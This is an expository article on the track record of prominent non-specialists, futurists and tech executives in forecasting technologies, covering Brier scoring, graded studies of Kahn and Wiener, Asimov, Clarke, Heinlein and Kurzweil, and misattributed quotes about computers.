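# How well prominent non-specialists have forecast transformative technologies

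## Who counts as a non-specialist elite and how predictions are scored

Many of the best-known predictions about new technology come from people who do not work on it. Company heads, politicians, novelists and newspaper columnists have told the public what computers, the internet, gene splicing and artificial intelligence (AI) would do, and by when. Governments, investors and voters have acted on some of these opinions, and similar people now speak regularly about AI, including about whether it could cause a catastrophe. The older predictions have a mixed record, and assessing it requires a definition of who belongs in the group and a rule for deciding when a prediction has come true.

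### Four kinds of forecaster

A non-specialist elite is a person whose standing comes from business, politics or public writing rather than research on the technology they are predicting. A domain expert does research or engineering on that technology. Pooled forecasters each give an estimate, and these are combined into a single number, called an aggregated forecast, usually by taking the median or a weighted average. The best-studied members of such pools are superforecasters, generalists who earned the name through top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers identified them in the Good Judgment Project, their entry in a tournament set up by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project recruited thousands of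 volunteers online, picked the top 2% each year, and put them into teams for the following year.

The head of a firm that builds the technology fits none of these groups, because this person is a well-informed insider with a stake in what other people believe. In *Navasky's Satire*, a column from the Reagan years, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader told readers to ask first whom each expert works for when experts disagree. He also gave extra weight to statements that harmed the speaker's own interests, such as the warnings of three General Electric nuclear engineers who gave up their careers to speak about the dangers of atomic energy.

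A person's label depends on the subject and the date. In 1975 Bill Gates wrote software for a living and was a domain expert on it. Twenty years later, as head of Microsoft, he was an interested insider on the future of personal computing. He is a non-specialist elite on vaccines, which he has funded on a very large scale, however well his staff brief him. Some people don't fit neatly into one group. Nader's column repeats a remark by Richard Woolley, Britain's Astronomer Royal, who called space travel "utter bilge" in 1956. Woolley was a distinguished scientist, but he studied stars, not rockets.

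Fame is a poor substitute for a forecasting record. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock compared Thomas Friedman, the *New York Times* columnist, with Bill Flack, a retired irrigation specialist from Nebraska who became a superforecaster. When asked which of them forecasts better, people tend to answer the easier question of which has the higher status. Nobody knows who forecasts better, because only Flack has a score. When Tetlock's team invited prominent pundits to join the forecasting tournament, more than 90% declined. Tetlock and Gardner, in *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It*, found this unsurprising, since a celebrity has little to gain from beating ordinary volunteers when everyone expects it.

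### What makes a prediction scoreable

To score a prediction, a judge needs a dated claim, a deadline, and an agreed test of whether the claim came true. Tetlock uses the clairvoyance test to check a question's wording: someone who could see the future perfectly should be able to answer yes or no without asking what the question meant.

Few famous predictions meet the criteria. In April 2007 Steve Ballmer, then chief executive of Microsoft, told a *USA Today* journalist in an on-stage interview that there was "no chance" of the iPhone winning "any significant market share". The blogger John Gruber (2007) quoted the longer passage, in which Ballmer was talking about all 1.3 billion phones sold and guessed that Apple might get 2% or 3% of them. Ballmer was also an insider with a stake in the outcome, since he wanted Microsoft's software on most of the rest. Fortune's *Dumb iPhone predictions*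 (2008) listed the remark only eighteen months later, though Ballmer had named no deadline and nobody had agreed what "significant" meant.

Whether Ballmer's forecast about the iPhone was right depends on which market he meant and what share counts as "significant". *Superforecasting*, by Tetlock and Gardner, as summarized by Lifeclub, checks the forecast against sales in the third quarter of 2013, when the iPhone had 42% of the American smartphone market but only about 6% of phones sold worldwide. Ballmer was wrong if "significant" means 5% of all phones, but right if it means 10%. His guess of 2% or 3% was too low by either measure, though far less absurd than its reputation suggests. Ballmer later added to the confusion in an interview reported by MacRumors (2016), where he recalled the quotation as a claim that iPhones "will never sell" and explained that he had not foreseen phone companies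 including the price in the monthly bill.

Forecasts from formal studies can be just as hard to score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviews old long-range forecasts. A 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is harder to check, because its makers never said how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. Another 1980 forecast put 400 cities above a million people by 2000, but the researchers who tried to check it had to guess because their sources had no figures for that exact year.

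Vague verbs also make predictions hard to score. Tetlock reports that people interpret "could" or "might" on its own as anything from about a 10% to an 85% chance, so a columnist who warns that something could happen is hard to prove wrong. A forecaster who gives no deadline can blame a miss on timing. One participant in Tetlock's earlier research predicted in 1992 that Russia and Ukraine would be at war by 1997, and described Crimea as a particular Russian obsession. He scored terribly on the five-year question, but much of what he had described took place in 2014. Whether he deserves credit depends on whether his forecast is read as being about the war itself or about when it would happen.

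### Feasibility, arrival and effects

Predictions about technology tend to mix claims about whether something is feasible, when it will arrive, and what it will do to society. A person can be right about one and wrong about the others.

One working example refutes a claim that something cannot be done, as the first satellites and crewed flights refuted Woolley, but no number of failures quite refutes a claim that it can be done some day. Predictions that a technology will arrive are the easiest to score once they include a year, but "arrival" still needs a definition. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish the first existence of a capability, probably inside one company, from its use in everyday products and from its measurable effects on the economy or security. In American manufacturing, sector-wide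 productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after the first factories adopted it. Sarma and colleagues add that an AI researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Software spreads faster than electric motors did, so these gaps may now be shorter.

Predictions about effects are the hardest of all to settle, since people who agree that a technology arrived may still dispute what it changed.

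### The Brier score, with an example

When a forecaster gives a probability and the outcome is known, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For yes-or-no questions it is the average squared gap between the probability and the result:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here f is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right on every question scores 0, one who is certain and wrong on every question scores 1, and one who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

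Suppose two people each forecast five invented events involving a new gadget over the coming year. They lean the same way on every question, but the bold forecaster is always 95% confident and the cautious one always 80%. The last column is a baseline, a mechanical forecast that a useful forecaster should beat. It assumes that things mostly stay as they are and gives every event a 10% chance. Squared gaps are in brackets.

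| Event by year's end | Happened? | Bold | Cautious | "No change" baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gadget goes on sale | Yes | 0.95 (0.0025) | 0.80 (0.04) | 0.10 (0.81) |
| It sells a million units | No | 0.95 (0.9025) | 0.80 (0.64) | 0.10 (0.01) |
| A government bans it | No | 0.05 (0.0025) | 0.20 (0.04) | 0.10 (0.01) |
| Its price halves | No | 0.05 (0.0025) | 0.20 (0.04) | 0.10 (0.01) |
| A rival buys the maker | No | 0.05 (0.0025) | 0.20 (0.04) | 0.10 (0.01) |
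| **Brier score** | | **0.1825** | **0.16** | **0.17** |

Both forecasters called four events out of five correctly, but the bold one scored worse than the cautious one and slightly worse than the mechanical rule. Nearly all of the bold forecaster's penalty came from one confident miss. At these settings, boldness improves the score only for someone who is right more than seven times in eight.

The score also gives people a reason to state the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely and states the probability f can expect a score of 0.8 × (1 − f)² + 0.2 × f². This is lowest, at 0.16, when f is 0.8. Stating 100% raises it to 0.20, and stating 50% raises it to 0.25. Scores that reward honesty in this way are called "strictly proper". *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a test of forecasting by AI systems and people, uses the score for this reason.

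Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often they are right. The cautious forecaster was 80% sure each time and right 80% of the time, which is perfect calibration. The bold one was 95% sure and also right 80% of the time, which is overconfidence. Calibration is only part of skill. Since one of the five events happened, giving each a 20% chance would also have been perfectly calibrated and would also have scored 0.16, without identifying which event was more likely. That 20% is known only in hindsight, so a fair baseline has to rest on what people knew beforehand.

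Five questions are too few to show much about a forecaster's skill. If the gadget had sold a million units, the bold forecaster would have scored 0.0025, the cautious one 0.04 and the baseline 0.33, and the bold one would have looked very skilled. Tetlock suggests that about 50 questions over a year give a person reasonable feedback.

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worked through ten forecasts of rain. They scored 0.19, against 0.42 for someone who said 30% every time, which was how often it rained. He also tabulated 85 forecasts and found that when forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time. Brier added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are double the modern ones. The IARPA tournament used his original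 version, so its scores need halving before comparison with newer ones.

### Why a list of blunders has no accuracy rate

Most non-specialist elites have never given enough probabilities for anyone to calculate a Brier score. Their predictions survive as quotations, which people remember because they were striking, so the record is subject to a selection effect. Nader's column describes how the journalist Victor Navasky gathered material for *The Experts Speak* by asking the public to send in examples of experts being wrong. Its publisher, Penguin Random House, advertises a couple of thousand of them. Nobody can calculate an error rate from that number without knowing how many predictions the experts made in total. The book also mixes politicians, scientists and record companies, and collections of this kind pick up misattributed quotations.

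Striking successes mislead in the same way. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang's *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) used a formal model, experiments and a *Wall Street Journal* survey of economists to show that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment, since people who make wild forecasts often get a few right. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* cites Sung Won Sohn, one of the few who foresaw a jump in inflation, who had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous survey rounds. At Tetlock's seminar, the political scientist Robert Axelrod applied the idea to leaders, arguing that people reach high office partly because their gambles succeeded and then mistake some of that luck for judgment.

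Question selection can affect even careful studies. Tetlock's research on political experts found that they barely beat chance, but the economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had left out questions the experts would have thought too easy. Caplan thought the study showed that experts were overconfident about contested questions but gave little evidence about matters on which they agree. His objection was untested, but it applies to any comparison between groups. A politician who makes only safe predictions can outscore an engineer who makes difficult ones, so the comparison is fair only when both answer the same questions or are scored against the same baseline.

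### Long-range and one-off events

Predictions are harder to score the further ahead they look. Nader tells a story in which the economist John Kenneth Galbraith begged the futurist Herman Kahn to return to the present century "so we can judge you". Muehlhauser tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be, but learned little from past exercises because they rarely gave probabilities and usually allowed no comparison with a baseline. Most Good Judgment Project questions ran for one to six months. Tetlock's earlier study asked about periods of up to 25 years, but only a few of its ten-year forecasts had come due when he published in 2005.

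Human-level AI is also hard to score because it is a single event. Sarma and colleagues point out that no forecasts of it have resolved, so nobody has a track record on it. They doubt that good calibration on short, well-specified questions carries over to it. Their report finds no empirical basis for weighting AI researchers' knowledge of the technology against superforecasters' skill at forecasting. Even when the date is known, each forecaster will have only one outcome to be scored on, which is very little evidence, as the gadget example shows.

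It is also unclear what would count as the event. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Tetlock's seminar that people kept asking him in what year computers would reach human-level intelligence, and that he refused to answer because the question was "ill-formed". Forecasting platforms avoid this problem by writing concrete criteria. Sarma and colleagues warn that these criteria narrow the target, which probably makes the platforms' predicted dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

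Forecasts can also change what happens. Gordon Moore's 1965 projection of progress in computer chips rested on five data points, according to Brooks, and the industry then spent decades working to keep pace with it. A warning can also defeat itself by prompting people to prevent the harm, as some people say happened with the year 2000 computer bug. IARPA's remedy was to ask how likely an outcome would be if the government adopted a particular policy. But only one of the policies is ever tried, so forecasts about the alternative are never scored.

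## Long-range forecasts by leaders, futurists and novelists since 1955

In 1955 the business magazine *Fortune* asked a group of eminent Americans to describe the United States of 1980, and a year later it collected their essays in a book, *The Fabulous Future*. According to Kirkus Reviews, the contributors included David Sarnoff, chairman of the electronics company RCA; Crawford Greenewalt, head of the chemical company DuPont; the union leader George Meany; Treasury Secretary George Humphrey; and Adlai Stevenson, who had run for president in 1952. The specialist among them was the mathematician John von Neumann (1955), who had created the early computer MANIAC and sat on the Atomic Energy Commission.

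### Fortune's America of 1980

Much of the book is too vague to score. Stevenson foresaw "the most extraordinary growth any nation or civilization has ever experienced", Meany expected "ever-rising" living standards, and Sarnoff thought the material progress of 1955 would look like "a fumbling prelude" by 1980, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Utopia lost*. Greenewalt was a chemical engineer by training, but Kirkus noted that he wrote about progress only in general terms.

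Some of the essays were more concrete. Brookings' *Technology's dominant role in our "Fabulous Future"* lists several of their claims without attributing them to individual authors. The table lists these alongside von Neumann's technical claims in *Can We Survive Technology?*, his essay for the series.

| Claim | Who made it | Situation in 1980 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy will be free | *Fortune* authors; von Neumann wrote "may be", "a few decades hence" | Oil prices had jumped in 1973 and again in 1979 | Wrong |
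| Most transport will run on atomic power | *Fortune* authors | Submarines and a few ships did | Wrong |
| Small atomic generators will power houses | *Fortune* authors | None on sale | Wrong |
| People will commute by personal helicopter | *Fortune* authors | Very few did | Wrong |
| Computers will help run industry, logistics and planning | von Neumann | Routine in large organisations | Right |
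| People will deliberately alter the climate, "probably" in a few decades | von Neumann | Small cloud-seeding projects with disputed results | Wrong |
| Medicine will conquer polio | *Fortune* authors | A handful of American cases a year | Right |

The polio forecast was safe because Jonas Salk's vaccine had passed its field trials in April 1955. Brookings also counts "calculating machines" as a correct forecast, but von Neumann was describing computers already at work, some with 10,000 vacuum tubes and only a few errors a day or week. The essays did worse on economics. They forecast an end to serious recessions, but the United States had a deep one from 1973 to 1975 and entered another in January 1980.

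The home generators resemble an idea that Sarnoff had been promoting. In 1954 he presented a battery that drew its power from radioactive material. Television Digest (1954) put its output at one microwatt, so a 60-watt light bulb would have needed sixty million of them. It also reported that Sarnoff hoped such batteries would run home appliances, replace car batteries and perhaps become a major source of electricity. He compared the battery to Michael Faraday's first generator, which was also feeble and led to the power stations at Niagara Falls. That comparison leaves out the many weak devices that stayed weak. The radioactive ingredient never became cheap enough for ordinary buyers, according to the website RF Cafe, which reprints a Radio & TV News article about a nuclear-powered watch, *Miniature Atomic-Powered Battery* (1957).

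Sarnoff did better on electronics, where he was an insider with a stake in the industry. In a 1940s speech reported by Radio Age, he foresaw pocket-sized television sets. Shops sold them by 1980, though they ran on ordinary batteries instead of the specks of nuclear material he had imagined. In another speech, reported by Time, he said that within seven years transistors would take electronics into many fields that vacuum tubes could not serve. They did, but the motorless air conditioners he expected to follow never became common.

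In 1954, *Life* predicted that by 1976 Americans would have jets, computers, colour television, superhighways and doubled living standards. All four technologies spread as predicted, and incomes grew strongly but did not quite double. Each technology already worked somewhere in 1954, so *Life* was forecasting the spread of existing inventions. Vice President Richard Nixon's 1956 promise of a four-day, 30-hour week "in the not too distant future" had no such basis, and the four-day week has not become the norm.

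### How von Neumann reasoned

Von Neumann was as wrong about energy as his fellow contributors, but he set out his reasoning step by step, so a reader can see where it failed. He wrote that reactors were only fifteen years old, that most of the effort so far had gone into making plutonium for weapons, and that a decade of industrial work would make reactors far cheaper. Splitting heavy atoms was also just one way of releasing nuclear energy, and more abundant sources might follow. He concluded that energy might become free, "just like the unmetered air". The physics was reasonable, but abundant fuel would not make power free, because most of the cost of nuclear electricity lies in building the plant. Decades after his target date, fossil fuels still supplied more than 80% of the world's energy, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Energy, the repressed*.

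Von Neumann also suggested in 1955 that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, which was an unusual thing to tell business readers at the time. Because the climate depends on how much sunlight the earth keeps, he argued, spreading a thin layer of dark material over polar ice would melt it, at a cost comparable to building a railway system. He saw predicting the side effects as the main difficulty and thought science would soon be able to do it. He was right about the mechanism but too optimistic about prediction, even though computer weather forecasting was one of his own fields.

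Von Neumann also varied his confidence from claim to claim. He had "no doubt" that computers would move into industrial control, and they did. He said climate intervention would "probably" come, and only that energy "may" be free. Unlike the economist Herbert Simon two years later, he did not claim that machines would soon match human thinkers. He said it would be "presumptuous" to answer firmly whether there would be a major war before 1980. His calibration was far from perfect, since he also had "little doubt" that people could change the climate on any scale they wished.

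The essay's discussion of technology's effects has held up best. Von Neumann argued that useful and dangerous techniques lie too close together for anyone to ban only the dangerous ones, and that whoever broke a ban would gain a military advantage. He offered no "complete recipe" for survival and, according to LawSnap's *Can We Survive Technology*, put his hope in "patience, flexibility, intelligence". None of this can be scored as a prediction, but it was more useful to a reader in 1955 than the others' general optimism.

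### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*. The book drew on five years of the institute's research and made Kahn the leading figure in professional futurism. It listed 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely by the end of the century.

In 2002, Richard Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to grade each forecast on the list from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). He counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 ("Okay") or better, and about 45% passed, according to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016). The panel gave its best grades to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. Two of the four worst-graded forecasts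 were about human hibernation, and the other two were about nuclear explosives for mining and cheap missile defence. As in the *Fortune* essays, forecasts about handling information did well and those about civilian uses of nuclear energy did badly.

Whether 45% is a good score depends partly on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates on their list. This could mean that they expected 90–95 of the innovations to happen, or only that they thought most of them had a good chance, perhaps 65–90%. Muehlhauser favours the more confident reading because of a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which Kahn and Wiener would have taken "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Those odds correspond to probabilities of about 17% to 83%, so they should have considered anything on the main list more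 than 83% likely.

On that reading the two men did very badly. If they gave every item a 92.5% chance and 45% came true, their Brier score would be about 0.47, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Even on the generous reading of 65% per item, they were overconfident and would score 0.29.

The hit rate is harder to judge, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same 100 innovations were. Muehlhauser points out that without that baseline, it is difficult to say which forecasts were bold and which were obvious. Vague wording also made some forecasts hard to score. The judges agreed closely about satellite broadcasts but disagreed about "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

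### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics replied that people have always been bad at predicting the distant future. To test that claim, he asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) explained that he chose them because they were famous for entertaining readers, which avoided selecting people for having been right.

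Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and ignored their novels. Its staff and contractors extracted the predictions and marked each one right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". They also rated its difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for "prescient, no trend to go off". Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time horizon of the author's dated ones. Karnofsky then kept those with a horizon of at least 30 years.

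| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, ignoring ambiguous | Share right, counting all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Some of Asimov's 1964 forecasts for 2014 were accurate. He wrote that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would be in preparation, and that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read books. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke predicted in 1964 that in perhaps fifty years satellites would let people reach their friends anywhere on Earth and do business from Tahiti or Bali as easily as from London. He was nearly a specialist in that subject, having proposed communications satellites in 1945. His 1949 forecast of robot explorers "dotted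 all over Mars" by about 1983 was much too early.

Heinlein did worst, and he did far worse on difficult predictions, getting one right and sixteen wrong. Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on difficult predictions than on the rest, even though difficult forecasts ought to fail more often. Hindsight may be part of the explanation, because a grader who knows that a forecast came true will find it easier to call it prescient.

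Another weakness is that few of the predictions would make good forecasting questions. Only 25 of the 458 in the table were difficult, dealt purely with technology and had a definite date. Arb marked eleven of those right, seven wrong and seven ambiguous or near misses.

Choosing the most celebrated writers may also have favoured good forecasters. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post suggested that science fiction becomes classic partly because its picture of the future holds up.

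### Futurists under a stricter grader

The software engineer Dan Luu graded a different group in 2022 and got much lower figures. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid choosing the names himself, and judged their predictions as written. He counted near misses as wrong, and if a forecast joined several developments with "and", all of them had to happen. He excluded predictions that something "may" happen.

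The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 4 of 59 predictions right, or 7%. The business author Patrick Dixon got 8 of 79 right, or 10%, in the opening chapters of *Futurewise* (1998). The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on roughly the first half of *Visions* (1997), but that score rests on few predictions. Luu says it would double if he gave full marks to the one forecast that got half marks, which implies that he graded fewer than twenty and that the total was half a point. The forecasts of Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, and John Naisbitt, who wrote *Megatrends*, were mostly too vague to grade.

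Luu attributes many of the failures to forecasters applying one big idea to everything. Kurzweil, whose idea was accelerating growth, wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year annually within ten years. Luu found that it had actually been rising by about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that the gains were slowing. Dixon saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that households would have many of them by 2005. He was roughly right about the price but did not work out what people would do once they had mobile phones.

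Pessimists did no better in Luu's more informal survey. His main example is the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Nothing on that scale happened, and Ehrlich changed the wording to "1970s and 1980s". He could not claim that his warning had prevented the famines, because he had said they would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now".

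### Karnofsky against Luu

Karnofsky concluded that the record looked "fine". He called the three novelists collectively mediocre, but said that casual guesses by professional entertainers had come true often enough to show that people can make useful long-range predictions. He accepted that old forecasters were overconfident, citing Kahn and Wiener, but rejected the charge that they could not make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right, since hit rates of 40–50% kept turning up. He argued that much more work had gone into forecasts of transformative AI, and that even a 50% chance of being right would be reason enough to take them seriously.

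Luu replied that Karnofsky was rounding up. Luu's first complaint is that Karnofsky's percentages leave out near misses. Among Asimov's difficult, dated predictions about technology, Arb marked five right, one wrong and four ambiguous or near misses. Karnofsky's rule leaves out those four and gives 83%, while counting them all as failures gives 50%. Luu would drop the truly ambiguous cases and count only the near misses as wrong, so his figure would fall between 50% and 83%.

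He also thinks Arb gave credit for statements that were not predictions. One passage marked "unambiguously right" consists of questions about how computers might affect professional sport. Others say only that something "may well" happen or that an existing trend will continue.

Disputes over grading can raise or lower a forecaster's score. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb marked this wrong, and a commenter on Karnofsky's post objected that Sputnik flew eight years later. Arb's data collector replied that Heinlein had been describing an elderly aunt retiring to the Moon, and so meant mass travel. The same commenter challenged a "right" grade for Heinlein's forecast that a continent-wide radar net and an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. The data collector changed the grade to ambiguous, but the commenter considered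 the forecast a complete miss. Heinlein has only 60 predictions marked right or wrong, so each change moves his score by one or two percentage points.

The sharpest disagreement is about Kurzweil. In a volunteer project that Stuart Armstrong ran on LessWrong, readers rated 105 of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019 from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Karnofsky reported that 52% were flatly false, but still placed Kurzweil's overall record between "mediocre" and "fine", citing some notable hits and an earlier set of predictions about 2009 that had split about evenly. Luu objected that the percentages came from adding up every vote, although raters had skipped any predictions they chose to. When he averaged the votes on each prediction instead, only 3 of the 105 (about 3%) rounded to "true", compared with 12% under Karnofsky's method.

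Luu is right that adding up votes gives extra weight to the predictions with the most raters. But averaging is biased too, because it counts a prediction as "true" or "false" only when nearly all raters agree. This shrinks the "false" group to 32 of the 105 predictions and leaves most of the list in between. Neither method makes Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 look accurate.

Luu's rules also lower the scores. He left out some of Dixon's successful forecasts because they were too easy, such as the prediction that mainstream television would lose prime-time viewers, which was already happening, and he gave no credit to forecasts that came true a few years late. Kurzweil expected computers to be making their own art and music by 2019, and AI image generators reached the public in 2022. That forecast would have misled anyone planning around the date, but it was fairly good about what was coming.

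The clearest test of how leniency affects scores is a case where Luu graded the same predictions twice. In 2004 Steve Yegge, a software engineer who worked at Amazon and then Google, published nine predictions about his industry. Luu gave him 4.5 out of 9 (50%) for the predictions as written, and between 7 and 8 (78–89%) when he gave credit for getting the direction right. This difference is larger than the gap between Asimov's and Heinlein's scores. Leniency may also explain how Peter Diamandis, Kurzweil's business partner, could credit Kurzweil with 86% accuracy by counting forecasts that were a year or two late, while citing a list that Luu scored at 7%.

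Using software instead of human graders does not remove disagreement over grades. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer had an AI model extract and grade the predictions in one Asimov article using Arb's scale. Ten of the predictions it extracted matched Arb's, and it gave seven of those the same grade. It generally graded more harshly than Arb.

Some of the gap between the two men's figures probably reflects a real difference between the forecasters, since Luu accepts that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would still score well above his futurists if he regraded them strictly. The two men also want different things from a forecast. Karnofsky wants to know whether non-obvious ideas about the distant future are sometimes right, and they are. Someone deciding what to build by a given year needs forecasts that hold up as written, and Luu's futurists supplied very few. Neither man compares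 the forecasts with a simple baseline, and Karnofsky admits that he has no clear benchmark for a good score.

Luu and Karnofsky disagree more deeply about whether extra effort improves accuracy. Luu found that in a long report on AI timelines that Karnofsky relied on, the probability of transformative AI ranged from 34% to 88% depending on how fast computing was assumed to get cheaper. He thought the report's assumption about that price had little evidence behind it, so the final probability made the report look more rigorous without adding knowledge. His criticism concerns the method and does not show whether the forecast was too early or too late.

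### Why Microsoft's leaders did better

Luu also looked at people who were not futurists, including Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s. Internal memos by Bill Gates, his colleague Nathan Myhrvold and others became public through the antitrust case against the company. The memos have no firm deadlines, so Luu could not give them a percentage score. Overall, he judged them as accurate as Yegge's predictions, which scored 7 or 8 out of 9 when graded leniently, and more ambitious. For instance, the executives foresaw that the web browser could become a more important platform than any operating system, and described how this might cost Microsoft control of the internet.

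Luu credits their success to detailed knowledge. These executives understood how the technologies worked and affected each other, heard constantly from engineers and customers, and reviewed their own failures, such as the operating system OS/2. Futurists who misread Moore's law, by contrast, could have learned from any undergraduate course of the time that the rapid gains in chip speed were unlikely to last. Incentives may also have helped, because a chief executive who misleads colleagues in a private memo hurts the company, while exaggerating in a public speech may help it.

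The comparison is weaker evidence than the futurists' grades, because Luu chose the accurate forecasters from memory after everyone on Wikipedia's list had done badly. He acknowledges that this could favour people who were lucky, but argues that luck can't explain the memos, because they were right in such detail and for the right reasons. He also names a counterexample from the same company, Steve Ballmer, who dismissed the iPhone in 2007 despite having information as good as his predecessors'.

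## Early predictions about computers, automation and home use

The three most quoted mistakes about computers also come from heads of companies in the business, who were insiders with a commercial interest rather than prominent non-specialists. Thomas Watson of IBM is said to have seen a world market for about five computers, Ken Olsen of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) to have seen no reason to have one at home, and Bill Gates to have thought 640K of memory was enough for anybody. None of the three quotations is well documented in its familiar wording.

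### Watson, Olsen and Gates

People usually date the Watson line to 1943. Sciencebase's *Predictive text* (2015) reports that no speech or document contains it, and that it first appeared in 1986 on Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups. *A fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (Bott, 2005) notes that Watson's biographer, Kevin Maney, also doubts he said it. Freakonomics, citing the *Yale Book of Quotations*, gives IBM's explanation that someone garbled remarks from a stockholders' meeting in April 1953. Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., told the meeting that IBM had shown plans for one machine, the 701, to about 20 organisations, expecting five orders, and had received 18.

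A similar forecast did come from a specialist, though the evidence is a recollection from nineteen years later. Lord Bowden, who joined the British computer maker Ferranti in 1950, said in a 1969 lecture that he had consulted Douglas Hartree, a leading British expert on calculating machines. Hartree thought the three digital computers then under construction would meet the whole country's needs. *Three digital computers* (JJJRLandau, 2008) drew attention to the lecture. Howard Aiken, who designed one of the first large American computers, was also too cautious. In 1955 he said it would be an "amazing coincidence" if the logic of a machine for solving equations also suited a department store's billing. Cook, who posted the remark, reads it as a judgement about practicality, since Aiken thought scientific machines were far from ideal for business.

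Kenneth Olsen supposedly told the World Future Society in Boston in 1977 that there was "no reason for any individual to have a computer in his home". Fred Shapiro, who edits the *Yale Book of Quotations*, could find no record of the remark from around that time, according to his message in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote* (Shapiro, 2016), a discussion on the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Another message in the discussion traces the quote's fame to *The Experts Speak*, Navasky's anthology of expert errors. The compilers got it from David Ahl, a former DEC employee, in 1982.

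Olsen later said he had meant a central computer running the household, not a personal machine. Comments that Goranson found in a 1982 article partly support him. Olsen said there that DEC had internally demonstrated several tabletop computers with screens in the 1970s, so he knew that small machines were possible. But he added that home computers were "in closets unused", which suggests that he was still underrating the demand for them in 1982. The Centre for Computing History, a British museum, suggests he wanted to keep his staff focused on DEC's large machines, but that would be an odd purpose for a speech to futurists.

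Gates's line about computer memory has the best evidence, though not in its famous wording. The IBM PC of 1981 gave programs at most 640 kilobytes of memory, ten times the 64 kilobytes that Gates took as his starting point. The magazine *InfoWorld* then printed several versions of his view of that limit. *Did Bill Gates say 640k ought to be enough for everyone* reproduces one from 1985, which quotes him as saying "we thought nobody would ever need that much memory", without giving a source. In November 1988 a columnist wrote that Gates had once called 640K more than anyone needed (Shapiro 2010). The familiar wording, "640K ought to be enough for anyone", appeared in January 1990, according to the mailing-list thread *Quote*.

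Gates has always denied saying that 640K of memory would be enough for anybody. ABC News quotes his reply that nobody in computing would say "that a certain amount of memory is enough for all time". When Shapiro appealed for a source, he received about 100 responses but no proof, Channel Daily News reported. In a recorded talk in 1989, however, Gates said that in 1981 he had felt he was providing "enough freedom for 10 years". This is compatible with his denials, because he expected the memory to be enough for ten years, not for all time. A reader commenting on Imran On Tech (2007) thought the statements were contradictory. The ten-year forecast ran until 1991 and was wrong, since Gates was already explaining in 1989 that the limit had become a problem.

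### The Triple Revolution memorandum

Some computer specialists underestimated how many computers people would want, but a group of intellectuals warned that machines were about to take most of the work. On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum that mostly concerned automation but also covered nuclear weapons and civil rights. Twenty-six people signed the covering letter, and the printed edition lists nine more. They included Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes; the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, who agreed "though not entirely"; Michael Harrington, who had written a well-known book on American poverty; and Gerard Piel, the publisher of *Scientific American*. Only two described themselves as consultants on computers or automation, but several were economists, so the group knew more about employment.

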